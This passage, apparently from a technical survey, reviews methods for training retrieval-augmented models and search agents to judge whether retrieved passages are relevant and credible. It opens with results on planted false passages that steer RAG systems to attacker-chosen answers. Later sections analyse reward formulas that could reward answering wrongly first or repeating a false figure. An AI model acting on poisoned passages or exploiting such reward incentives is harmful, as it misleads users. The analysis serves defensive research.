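This was close to a worst case, because the systems retrieved five texts per question and 89–100% of them were false. Self-RAG usually had no true passage to choose, so it could have resisted only by using its memory or declining to answer. A fairer test of its tokens would mix true and false passages. The basic system still gave the planted answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions even with such a mixture, when it retrieved 50 texts and about a tenth of them were false.

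The choice of language model may matter more for resisting poisoned texts than the design of the RAG system around it. *Architecture Matters* (2026) summarizes RAG Security Bench, a 2025 comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defenses. In that benchmark, poisoned texts also worked against advanced RAG designs, but systems built on Claude models resisted them markedly better.

Chen and colleagues tried a prompt inspired by Self-RAG on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any training. On their 2,250 questions with altered passages, the prompt raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.0%. Accuracy rose by 11 points when the alteration swapped one name for another and by 9 points for logical contradictions, but fell slightly for shifted dates and added distractors. A prompt that told the model to override passages that conflict with established facts did better than the reflection prompt, reaching 73.5%, although a model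 can follow that instruction just by checking the passage against its memory.

### Where would credibility labels come from?

Self-RAG's training method would allow a fifth type of reflection token for credibility, but someone would have to supply the labels. GPT-4 can label relevance and support from the text it is given, but judging whether that text is true requires more than the text.

One option is to ask a language model which claims are credible, as *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does without training. It breaks documents into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "human brain, contains, 97 billion neurons". A language model other than the one that answers scores the credibility of each statement in advance, and the system combines this score with the statement's relevance to the question. But the statements have no author or date attached,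 so the score must depend largely on what the scoring model learned in training.

Training a smaller model on such labels would create another problem, because GPT-4 might mark a passage as false based on a fact the smaller model has not learned. The smaller model could then predict the label only from features of the passage such as its source, tone and style. It might learn which sources tend to be reliable, or to recognize the writing of whatever model produced the false passages.

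Labels can also come from information about the document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use labels of high, medium or low credibility that appear next to each document. In the training data, about 15,000 examples, the labels came from the retriever's relevance scores. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that referred to the labels, with the correct answers in its prompt. For the tests, Pan and colleagues also took account of each document's age and source:

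$$\text{credibility} = \min(\text{relevance adjusted for age},\ \text{source reliability}).$$

One test used four-option multiple-choice questions about the news. The researchers had language models write fake articles and gave these the lowest source rating, and they gave articles from reputable news sites the highest. Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% with them. A trained Mistral model of the same size answered 61% correctly. Models therefore need training even to use credibility labels, and the trained model still missed almost four questions in ten although every fake article had a low label. The researchers judged credibility themselves, so the test does not show that a model could do so.

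Reference answers are a cheaper source of labels. A program could mark a passage as false whenever its answer differs from the reference, without relying on any model's memory. This works only for questions with known answers, and a model trained only on familiar facts could still learn to predict the labels by checking passages against its own memory. Reinforcement learning also relies on reference answers, and some researchers have combined it with explicit reflection.

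### Rewarding judgments about search results

In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent to state a goal with every query. After reading the results, the agent writes "true" if they meet the goal and "false" if it needs to search again. The researchers used about 1,000 examples from GPT-4o to teach the agent this format, then improved its behavior with GRPO.

During the reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini sees the goal, the results and the agent's judgment, and decides whether the judgment is right. The total reward is

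$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \sum_i 0.1\,m_i,$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ depends on exact match and correct formatting, and $m_i$ is the grade for the judgment after search $i$. Suppose the goal is to find the number of neurons in the brain and the search returns only Passage B. The results contain a number, so "true" is a reasonable judgment and should earn the extra 0.1. The reward trains the agent to judge relevance, but not truth or source credibility.

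Without this reward, the agent's judgments were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The reward made them more accurate and raised exact match by 6.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 6.9 points on Bamboogle, two datasets of questions that require several facts. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its gain is about nine more correct answers. The gains on two similar datasets were under 1.5 points. In another ablation covering more datasets, the reward added only 0.8 points on average.

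The 7-billion-parameter RE-Searcher agent averaged 44.9% across seven datasets, compared with 43.1% for the better version of Search-R1, which has no reflection step. Fu and colleagues also changed the first query by adding, removing or replacing a word. The share of right answers that became wrong was 8.57 percentage points lower for RE-Searcher than for Search-R1.

The researchers changed only the queries, not the documents, so the test measures whether an agent notices that a search went in the wrong direction. The paper nevertheless presents this as resistance to misleading signals. In one example, RE-Searcher found a novel with the same title as the work it was looking for, recognized the mistake and changed a keyword. A page with false information about the right work would still have met its search goal.

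### Rewarding corrected answers

TIRESRAG-R1, by He and colleagues, lets the agent reconsider its answer, search again and write a second answer, which then counts as final. The team designed it after studying a model they had trained with standard GRPO. A judge found that the model had already gathered enough evidence in 48% of its wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue, so better searching alone would not have fixed those errors.

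The new system combines four rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + a_t\,(0.6\,R_{\text{thinking}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{sufficient}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{reflection}}).$$

- $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.
- $R_{\text{thinking}}$ is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, including how well it uses the retrieved text.
- $R_{\text{sufficient}}$ is 1 if the judge finds that the evidence is enough to infer the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
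- $R_{\text{reflection}}$ is +1 if the model changes a wrong answer to a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

The factor $a_t$ stays close to 1 for most of training and falls toward 0 near the end, so that the answer reward dominates.

The thinking and sufficiency rewards measure support differently. If the agent has found only Passage B, it gets no sufficiency reward, because the passage does not support the reference answer of 86 billion. This gives it a reason to keep searching. The thinking reward can still be high for careful reasoning from the false passage. If the agent reasons perfectly from it and answers "97 billion", it earns 0.5 for the answer, because one of the two words matches, and 0.6 for its thinking, or 1.10 in total. Another response might reject the passage from memory and answer "86 billion". If the judge gives its reasoning only 0.2 for relying on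 an unsupported claim, it earns 1 for the answer and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for its thinking, or 1.12 in total, which is almost the same as the first response.

The reflection reward depends only on whether the answers are correct, so it does not directly train any of the four judgments about a passage. A model can earn it by weighing the sources again, or by replacing the passage's answer with one from memory. The formula also creates an incentive to answer wrongly at first because, all else equal, a model that corrects a wrong answer earns 0.3 more than one that is right the first time.

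On four sets of multi-step questions, TIRESRAG-R1 averaged 39.3% exact match, compared with about 35% for Search-R1 with the same base model. Removing the reflection reward lowered the average to 31.5%, below the 33.8% that ordinary GRPO achieved without any of the additional rewards. The rewards seem to depend on one another, so it is hard to isolate how much reflection contributes. He and colleagues also note that few training examples needed a correction.

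During training, He and colleagues discarded questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Without this filter, training collapsed and the average fell to about 16%. They used ordinary Wikipedia passages and planted no false ones, so it is unknown whether the agent would correct an answer it had taken from a false passage.

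## Supervised training on generated rationales

A reflection token records a verdict on a passage but gives no reason for it. Other researchers have trained models on rationales, written explanations of which documents matter and how they lead to the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering through Backtracking Correction* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two early methods. Chain-of-Note (2023) has a model write a note on each retrieved document before answering. RAFT (2024) trains a model on step-by-step answers to teach it to ignore distracting documents.

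Explanations of this kind are expensive to write by hand, so researchers usually have language models generate them.

### InstructRAG

In June 2024, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, showed that a fairly small model can write its own training explanations:

1. For each training question, a retriever finds five or ten Wikipedia documents.
2. Llama 3 8B receives the question, the documents and the correct answer. The prompt asks it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to that answer.
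3. A second copy of Llama 3 8B learns to write the same rationale from the question and documents alone.

The third step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The correct answer helped to produce the rationale, but it is not part of the learner's input. A version without training puts a few example rationales in the prompt instead.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the output contained the correct answer. Every row uses Llama 3 8B with retrieved documents.

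| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Training on short answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| Example rationales in the prompt | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Training on rationales | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

Rationales beat short answers on all five datasets, but the scoring checked whether an output mentioned the right answer, which can favor long outputs because they have more chances to mention it. When GPT-4o graded the Natural Questions outputs instead, the advantage fell from 9.1 points to 4.6.

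Wei and colleagues also varied what the first model saw when it wrote the rationales. The second model always received the documents.

| Training data | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales written from the documents and the answer | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Rationales written from the documents only | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Rationales written from the answer only | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Short answers, no rationales | 61.0 | 43.8 |

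Rationales written from the answer alone can't contain any real assessment of the documents. Training on them still preserved 3.5 points of the 5.2-point gain on PopQA and 1.4 of the 3.8 points on ASQA. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than assessment, such as recalling related facts before answering or writing more.

Results on programming problems support the same conclusion. With retrieved documents, the model trained on PopQA rationales solved 64.6% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 59.8% for the original model. Without documents, the score rose from 58.5% to 60.4%. Wei and colleagues noticed that the trained model wrote more comments explaining its code, so it had probably learned to give explanations more generally.

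The "noise" in the paper is mostly irrelevant Wikipedia text, and the experiments did not include planted falsehoods. The trained model handled this noise well, with its accuracy rising as the number of retrieved documents increased.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

Consider again the two passages about the brain, in which a university gives 86 billion neurons and an unsigned blog gives 97 billion. If the model writing the rationale receives "86 billion" as the correct answer, it might write:

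> Passage A is useful because it gives the number of neurons as 86 billion. Passage B is unhelpful because its figure is inaccurate.

If the dataset mistakenly listed "97 billion" as the correct answer, the model could write the same two sentences with the passages and figures swapped. It can compare each figure with the supplied answer without considering who published each passage, so the rationale justifies a verdict without showing how a reader could have reached it.

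The learner isn't given the supplied answer, so it can't make this comparison. The closest it can come is to compare the blog's figure with one it has memorized. If it has memorized 86 billion, it can predict the words "its figure is inaccurate" just by detecting that the blog gives a different number. Training on such rationales could therefore teach the learner to check passages against its memory while producing text that reads like an assessment of sources.

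To check quality, Wei and colleagues searched each rationale for the correct answer. When at least one document contained the answer, 98% of the rationales did too. But the model was given the answer in its prompt, so this result is mainly evidence that it followed instructions.

A different problem arises when no document contains the answer. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the retrieved documents contained the answer for only 40.7% of questions. For the rest, the model writing the rationale may be able to combine facts from several documents. If it can't, it has to rely on memory or invent a connection, and a model trained on the resulting rationale practices presenting remembered answers as conclusions from the documents.

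There is a good reply to this criticism. Because the learner does not see the answer, it has to predict the verdicts from the evidence it does have, and some of that evidence may be informative. Suppose the training set contains many conflicts between official pages and blogs, and the official page agrees with the supplied answer 80% of the time. A learner that treats both as equally likely to be right has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the verdict. If it learns to favor the official page with 80% probability, its loss falls to

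$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

It has then learned a useful cue about credibility, even if none of the rationales mentions the publisher. However, if the learner's memory matches the supplied answer 95% of the time, relying on memory lowers the loss to about 0.20. The source then adds little, so training strongly favors using it only where memory has no answer.

The ablation offers some support for this reply. Hiding the correct answer from the model that wrote the rationales lowered scores by only 1.0 point on PopQA and 1.2 on ASQA, so the method does not depend on that model seeing the answer, at least with ordinary Wikipedia documents. The evidence would be stronger if a learner resolved conflicts over unfamiliar facts better when publishers and dates were visible than when they were hidden.

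### Backtracking Correction

Feng and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether models learn more from reasoning than from labels alone. Their model reads five documents, explains whether each one is relevant, and then answers.

Such a chain is hard to learn in one piece. If a model judges each document correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time. An early mistake can also influence the later judgments. Backtracking Correction therefore begins at the end of the chain:

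1. The model first imitates a small set of explanations written by Llama 3 8B. The prompt for these explanations states whether the document is relevant and asks why.
2. The model then receives correct judgments of the first four documents, and writes the fifth judgment and the answer itself.
3. If it makes a mistake, it sees the correct labels and rewrites its response. Training makes the corrected version more likely and the mistaken one less likely.
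4. The process moves back one document at a time, until the model judges all five on its own.

Let $s$ be the question, the documents and the correct judgments so far, $o$ the mistaken continuation and $o^+$ the corrected one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid s)}\right),$$

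where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference version of it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the first step is imitation. The later ones train the model to prefer one of its own responses to another.

Feng and colleagues compared four methods of training Llama 2 7B on the same data. They scored each method by the percentage of outputs that contained the correct answer.

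| Training method | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, with each document read separately | 52.9 | 63.8 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Labels, with the documents read together | 53.5 | 62.1 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| Whole reasoning chains | 55.4 | 64.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 |
| Chains learned backwards | 58.4 | 68.1 | 47.6 | 44.5 |

Training on whole chains worked better than training on labels, and Backtracking Correction added another 2.2 to 4.2 points. The backward order does not account for all of that gain. On PopQA, preference training without it also did better than supervised training, and the backward order mainly made training more stable. The final scores are not especially high for a model of this size. Mistral 7B, an ordinary instruction-following model, did better on three of the four datasets when simply given the documents.

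The labels are a bigger problem for judging credibility. Feng and colleagues count a document as relevant only if it contains the reference answer, so the blog's claim of 97 billion neurons is "irrelevant" to the question of how many neurons the brain has. Such labels are useful for getting the right answer, but they conflate relevance with truth, and the model must learn to explain why a passage that directly addresses the question is irrelevant.

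The paper reports a case in which the rule goes wrong. The question was "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and the reference answer was "politician". One document described a Conservative politician of that name, and another described Colonel Henry Wemyss Feilden, an army officer and Arctic explorer. The trained model judged both documents relevant and answered "Arctic explorer", which was scored as wrong. The second document accurately answered the question, but its label was "irrelevant" because it described a different Henry Feilden from the one in the reference answer. If this case had come up during training, the correction step would have taught the model to replace a reasonable judgment with an unjustified one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such ambiguities are hard to avoid.

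### Reasoning traces for conflicting evidence

Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Conclusions*, separate some of the judgments that a single relevance label combines. They first posted the work in December 2025 and have since expanded it. Their models write a trace with three stages, which for the brain question could look like this:

1. **Document verdicts.** Passages A and B both directly answer the question, so each gets the verdict "supports". The other options are "partially supports" and "irrelevant". The model also rates the source quality of the university page as high and that of the blog as low.
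2. **Conflict type.** The model chooses "misinformation" from five options. The others are no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions and outdated information.
3. **Answer.** The model answers "86 billion" and cites Passage A. If the documents did not contain enough information, it would refuse to answer.

A committee of language models wrote the training annotations. For the document verdicts, each member saw the question and one document with its web address and date. The committee then voted, and the written reason came from a member that had chosen the winning verdict, so no model had to justify a verdict supplied in advance. The committee agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92 of 100 sampled documents.

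The traces still provide little training in judging credibility. The source rating is based on rough rules about the web address, and Jain and colleagues warn that it is not a ranking of publishers. Their conflict labels describe the supplied evidence and do not establish what is true. Only 20 of the 943 examples in the training and validation sets have the misinformation label.

The test set has 608 answerable questions and 128 that the model should refuse. For two of the four models, Jain and colleagues also trained a version on the final answers alone. The table shows the results with a 40-word prompt that does not mention the trace.

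| Model and training | Refusal score | Grounding | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 1.5 | 7.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers only | 79.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traces | 93.4 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 3.1 | 3.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answers only | 74.3 | 68.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, traces | 88.1 | 83.8 | 68.6 |

The refusal score is an F1 score, which is high only if the model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. Grounding is the share of claims that cite a supporting document. The untrained models score close to zero on grounding largely because the short prompt does not ask for citations. The last column covers the 487 questions with a single right answer.

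Training on answers alone produced about 85% of each model's total improvement in refusals. Adding the traces improved refusals by another 14 points and grounding by a similar amount. This comparison slightly favors the traces, because the models trained with traces also had 3–6% more examples and separate exercises for the individual stages.

Training on the traces did not make the models more accurate. After training, Llama's share of correct answers barely changed, and Qwen's fell by 7 points. Across four models and three prompts, the share rose in seven of twelve comparisons, which is consistent with chance. The first version of the paper reported that Qwen's share rose from 6.9% to 88.3% on a different test. Since the same untrained model gets 56–76% on the newer test, the 6.9% baseline probably reflects the earlier setup more than Qwen's ability.

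A model could do well on the refusal test partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. All 128 refusal questions came from an existing dataset, Trust-Align, which also supplied refusal questions for training, while the answerable questions came from other sources. The trained models seem to have learned more than this, because the answerable questions they wrongly refused had weaker evidence. On average, 12–20% of the documents for those questions supported an answer, compared with 41–43% for the questions they answered.

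Jain and colleagues did not directly measure how often a model's document verdicts, conflict type and answer were consistent with one another, but several of their results give indirect evidence. The models' verdicts matched the committee's for 74–87% of documents. If errors were independent, a model would get all five verdicts for a typical question right only 22–50% of the time. Yet the models correctly decided whether to answer or refuse for 93–98% of questions, so that decision can't depend on getting every verdict right.

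The researchers also gave the trained models correct annotations for one stage and let them complete the rest:

- Correct document notes raised grounding by 4.7 points on average and the share of right answers by 2.6 points. Grounding improved in all twelve comparisons, and right answers in nine.
- The correct conflict type raised the share of responses that handled the conflict appropriately by 1.3 points.
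- Neither changed the accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by more than 0.4 points, although it was already so accurate that there was little room for improvement.

The stages are therefore only loosely connected. Correct notes affect what the model writes and cites more than whether it answers. Audits that alter the written reasoning can test more directly how much the model's output depends on it.

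The scoring on misinformation questions is too unreliable to support strong conclusions. The test includes only 37 of them, and the language models that judged whether responses handled the conflict appropriately agreed with human reviewers just 58% of the time, slightly better than chance.

### What imitation can and cannot show

The models trained on traces wrote all three stages even with the 40-word prompt, so they had learned to imitate good reasoning without detailed instructions. If their verdicts are also accurate on new documents, some of what they learned carries over to unfamiliar cases. Neither result would show whether a verdict depends on the source, the content of the passage, the model's memory or a quirk of the dataset.

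The training objective makes this harder to tell because it counts every token. If the verdicts and conflict type take up 15 tokens of a 500-token trace, the other 97% are explanation and formatting. A model can therefore learn to sound careful long before its verdicts are reliable. Adding training examples that contain only the verdicts, as Jain and colleagues did, gives the verdicts more weight.

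Imitation also can't correct a consistent error in the examples. If every training rationale treats passages that disagree with the reference answer as irrelevant, a model that imitates the rationales perfectly will do the same.

To test whether the explanations matter, researchers could train a control model on rationales that keep the original verdicts and answers but take their reasons from other questions. If it judged new conflicts as well as a model trained on the original rationales, the content of the reasons would not have contributed to its judgment. Jain and colleagues plan to train a related control model on the same verdicts, conflict types and answers without arranging them into a trace, but they have not yet done so.

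## Reinforcement learning on ordinary search results

Reinforcement learning can avoid the consistent errors that a model picks up from written rationales, because the model learns from its own attempts. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) applied this idea to search agents, and several later systems build on its method.

### How Search-R1 works

Search-R1's output consists of four kinds of blocks, each between its own pair of tags:

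1. **Think.** The model reasons about what it knows and what it still needs.
2. **Search.** The model writes a query. The closing tag causes the surrounding software to pause the model and send the query to a retriever, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. **Information.** The software inserts the three best-matching passages.
4. **Answer.** The model gives a short final answer.

The model can repeat the first three blocks until it has taken four actions. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

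The prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information and allows unlimited searches. It does not mention unreliable or conflicting sources. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to solve the questions so that they could observe what training would produce without it.

The only reward is for an exact match with the reference answer. Search-R1 mainly uses PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. With the paper's settings, and leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the advantage of token $t$ is

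$$A_t = R - V_t,$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before that token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before the model searches for the number of neurons in the brain, and 0.8 once the university's passage has arrived. If the model then answers wrongly, the query gets an advantage of −0.4 and the answer −0.8, so the update discourages the answer more than the search. This eases the credit assignment problem, but the critic also learns only from final answers. It has no separate information about which passages were true.

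A search agent's response also contains text that the model did not write. If the update included the retrieved passages, a right answer would make the model more likely to write those passages itself. Search-R1 therefore masks them. Leaving out the terms that limit its size, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_t I_t\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from a passage. The model still reads the passages when it writes later tokens. Masking raised average exact match from 34.3% to 43.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 26.2% to 30.3% for one with 3 billion. It does not cover passages that the model restates in its own reasoning. If the model writes "the blog gives 97 billion" and the response earns a reward, the update reinforces those words like any others.

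Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on seven datasets. The table shows exact match for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no documents | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.1 |
| Supervised training, no documents | 31.8 | 35.4 | 12.1 | 20.7 |
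| Reinforcement learning, no documents | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 27.6 |
| No training, one search | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 improved on ordinary RAG by 12.7 points, a relative gain of about 41%. The gain extended to datasets outside the training data, so the agent had learned something general about searching and answering. But almost all the retrieved text was ordinary Wikipedia prose, so an agent that believed every relevant passage could have earned nearly the same rewards as one that judged each passage carefully.

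### Changing the reward

One way to give the agent more guidance is to reward good searches directly, as Jin and colleagues did in their follow-up study of May 2025. For a correctly formatted response, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_f + \lambda_r & \text{if it is wrong but a passage contains the reference answer} \\ \lambda_f & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

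The format reward $\lambda_f$ was 0.2 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one, and the retrieval reward $\lambda_r$ was 0.1. Average exact match fell in three of four comparisons:

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
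| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Larger retrieval rewards did more harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to search well, since a good search makes a right answer more likely. The retrieval reward also weakened the incentive to use what the search had found, which may also explain the harm. Under the reward formula, after a successful search, the larger model received 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, compared with 1 and 0.4 without the retrieval reward.

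The experiment tested only one kind of process reward, based on text matching. A passage can contain the words "86 billion" while calling the figure a myth or discussing something else. The result is therefore weak evidence about rewards for assessing passages, which Jin and colleagues did not try.

The format reward mattered more than the retrieval reward. It raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average from 30.3% to 38.9% under PPO, although it did not depend on the passages' content. Models that already followed instructions well gained little from it or did slightly worse. Much of what reinforcement learning teaches a weak model may be how to use the search tool and present an answer.

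A later comparison varied the reward for the answer itself. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on the MuSiQue dataset. They used three rewards, with three random seeds each:

- exact match;
- F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer;
- F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted response.

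Using exact match as the reward gave the worst results with every seed when runs had the same length, even when exact match was also the measure of success. The best run overall reached 35.2%, up from 9.2% before training. The researchers used the test questions to choose each run's best checkpoint, which somewhat inflates the absolute scores.

A likely reason is that exact match leaves many groups of responses without a training signal. Jayadas and colleagues sampled five responses per question. If each had a 9.2% chance of being right, all five would be wrong 62% of the time. F1 can still rank wrong answers by how close they are to the correct one.

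This ranking is a problem for judging credibility because it can favor a false answer over an abstention. Suppose the reference answer is "86 billion", and the model answers "97 billion" four times and "I don't know" once. Exact match gives all five responses 0, so the update favors none of them. F1 gives "97 billion" 0.5, because one of its two words matches, and "I don't know" 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2, so each false answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and the abstention gets −2. An update based on F1 would therefore make the model more likely to repeat the false figure.

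F1's advantage may not hold for other models. Jayadas and colleagues cite one comparison at 7 billion parameters that also favored F1, and another at 3 billion and above in which F1 did worse because the model stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty for this behavior reversed the result. None of these comparisons included a reward for the agent's assessment of its sources.

### What counts as noise

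Some researchers have deliberately trained agents on poor search results. This could teach the agents to judge credibility if the results included false answers, but in most of these experiments a "noisy" document is simply one that does not help.

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that makes up the results. They first collected real queries and documents, and had a language model label each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer its query and "noisy" if it did not. They then trained the simulated engine to write either type, depending on a single word in its prompt. For each query, it writes five documents of about 30 words each.

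When a fraction $u$ of the training steps is complete, the probability of noisy results is

$$P(u) = p_s + (p_e - p_s)\,\frac{4^{u} - 1}{3}.$$

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the probability rises from $p_s = 0$ to $p_e = 0.75$. In a run of 200 steps, it would be about 10% at step 50, 25% at step 100 and 46% at step 150. It rises from 0 to 25% for the smaller Qwen models and from 25% to 50% for the small Llama models.

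Two examples in the paper show the difference between the types. When the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the useful documents name Tom Dumoulin. The noisy ones mention prize money, awards and the runner-up of 1978, but none names a different runner-up for 2018. When the question is about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, the noisy documents describe the novel itself or its television adaptation. An agent can reject all these noisy documents because they don't answer the question.

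Some of the simulated documents contain falsehoods, including some of the useful ones. One useful document about the Tour puts Geraint Thomas third, although he won the race. Another gives the wrong year for Carr's sequel. Neither error affects the answer that earns the reward, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to detect them.

This setup may even discourage skepticism. The simulated engine's prompt includes the reference answer, so a document that directly answers the question will usually give the answer that earns the reward. In the four-policy example, this corresponds to training only on true passages, where trusting the passage is always rewarded. The snippets also include little information about authors or publishers that could help the agent learn whom to trust.

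The method works well as training for ordinary search. All the agents used Google at test time, and the 7-billion-parameter base model trained on simulated results averaged 40.9%, compared with 39.5% for one trained with real searches. Sun and colleagues estimate that a training run with about 64,000 queries costs $71 with their largest simulated engine and $587 with a commercial search service.

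They also credit the gradual increase in noise, which gave better results than a constant 50%. The small Qwen model averaged 34.5% with the schedule and 32.6% without it. But over a whole run, this model's schedule produces noisy results only about 10% of the time, so the two setups differ in the amount of noise as well as its order.

In *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of training examples matters, separately from how many distractors they contain. Their system, RAG-RL, does not search, but receives a question that requires several facts, all the documents needed to answer it, and up to 18 distractors. When they trained it on examples with varying numbers of distractors, its combined answer and citation score on MuSiQue was 51.1 whether the examples were sorted from easy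 to hard or shuffled. The model benefited from seeing some easy examples, regardless of when they appeared in training.

Huang and colleagues define distractors as documents that do not contain relevant information. The model must cite its sources, and earns

$$R = 5\,[\text{answer right}] + 5 \cdot \text{recall} - 2 \cdot (\text{number of wrong citations}) + R_{\text{format}}.$$

Recall is the share of the necessary documents that the model cites. If the model cites both necessary documents and one distractor, its citation reward is 5 − 2 = 3.

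This reward could train the model to judge credibility if the documents included false answers labeled as wrong citations. The model would then lose 2 points for citing the health blog for the number of neurons, even if it also cited the university. With RAG-RL's actual documents, the penalty trains the model not to cite irrelevant passages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary documents are always present, so the model never has to recognize that it lacks evidence.

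The ablation adds to the evidence that format accounts for much of the improvement. The table shows F1 scores on MuSiQue with distractors. Both trained models used the same mixture of the easiest and hardest examples for training.

| Reward during training | Answer F1 | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Format only | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| Format, answer and citations | 47.2 | 64.5 |

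A reward that ignored correctness produced 72% of the gain in answers and 43% of the gain in citations. Some of this gain probably comes from answers that the untrained model could already produce but presented badly. The rewards for content mattered more for citations than for answers, which suggests that the model learned to select relevant documents. Distractors still hurt its answers considerably, and its answer score rose from 47.2 to 65.1 when the researchers removed them.

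Documents like these test the agent's ability to recognize relevance but not its ability to judge which claims to believe. Ordinary search results occasionally include a plausible wrong answer, such as one from an outdated page, but neither ZeroSearch nor RAG-RL selected for such cases.

### Rewarding searches of trusted sites

On the open web, an agent can also improve its evidence by choosing where to search. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called WebFilter to use search operators, such as those that limit a query to a particular website or date range. For the brain question, it could restrict its search to university websites and might never encounter the blog.

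WebFilter's instructions explain the operators and tell the model to give priority to trusted sites, with Wikipedia and Chinese government pages among the examples. Instructions alone had little effect, as fewer than 10% of queries used the operators. The researchers therefore added two rewards:

- **Source restriction.** A program checks whether any query contains an operator.
- **Retrieval precision.** A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees the reference answer and the agent's response. It decides whether the answer is right ($z$) and whether the operators improved the search ($c$), giving 0 or 1 for each.

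For a correctly formatted response, the total reward is

$$R = 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F_1,$$

where $F_1$ measures the words shared with the reference answer. If this sum is zero but the agent used an operator, it earns 0.1 instead. A right answer is worth 0.8 without helpful operators and 1.0 with them.

The share of queries with operators rose above 75%. The table shows the effect on answers, measured by F1. Each row adds one reward to the row above it.

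| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra reward | 41.2 | 49.4 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Source restriction | 41.4 | 50.6 | 59.7 | 64.6 | 53.3 |
| Source restriction and retrieval precision | 40.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 55.1 |

The agent's use of operators increased more than sevenfold with the first reward, but the average score rose by only 1.3 points. The second reward added 1.8 points, mostly on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. It also includes a new reward for right answers, so the gain may not come from better choice of sources. Bamboogle is a small set, and the 8.5-point gain on it is about eleven questions.

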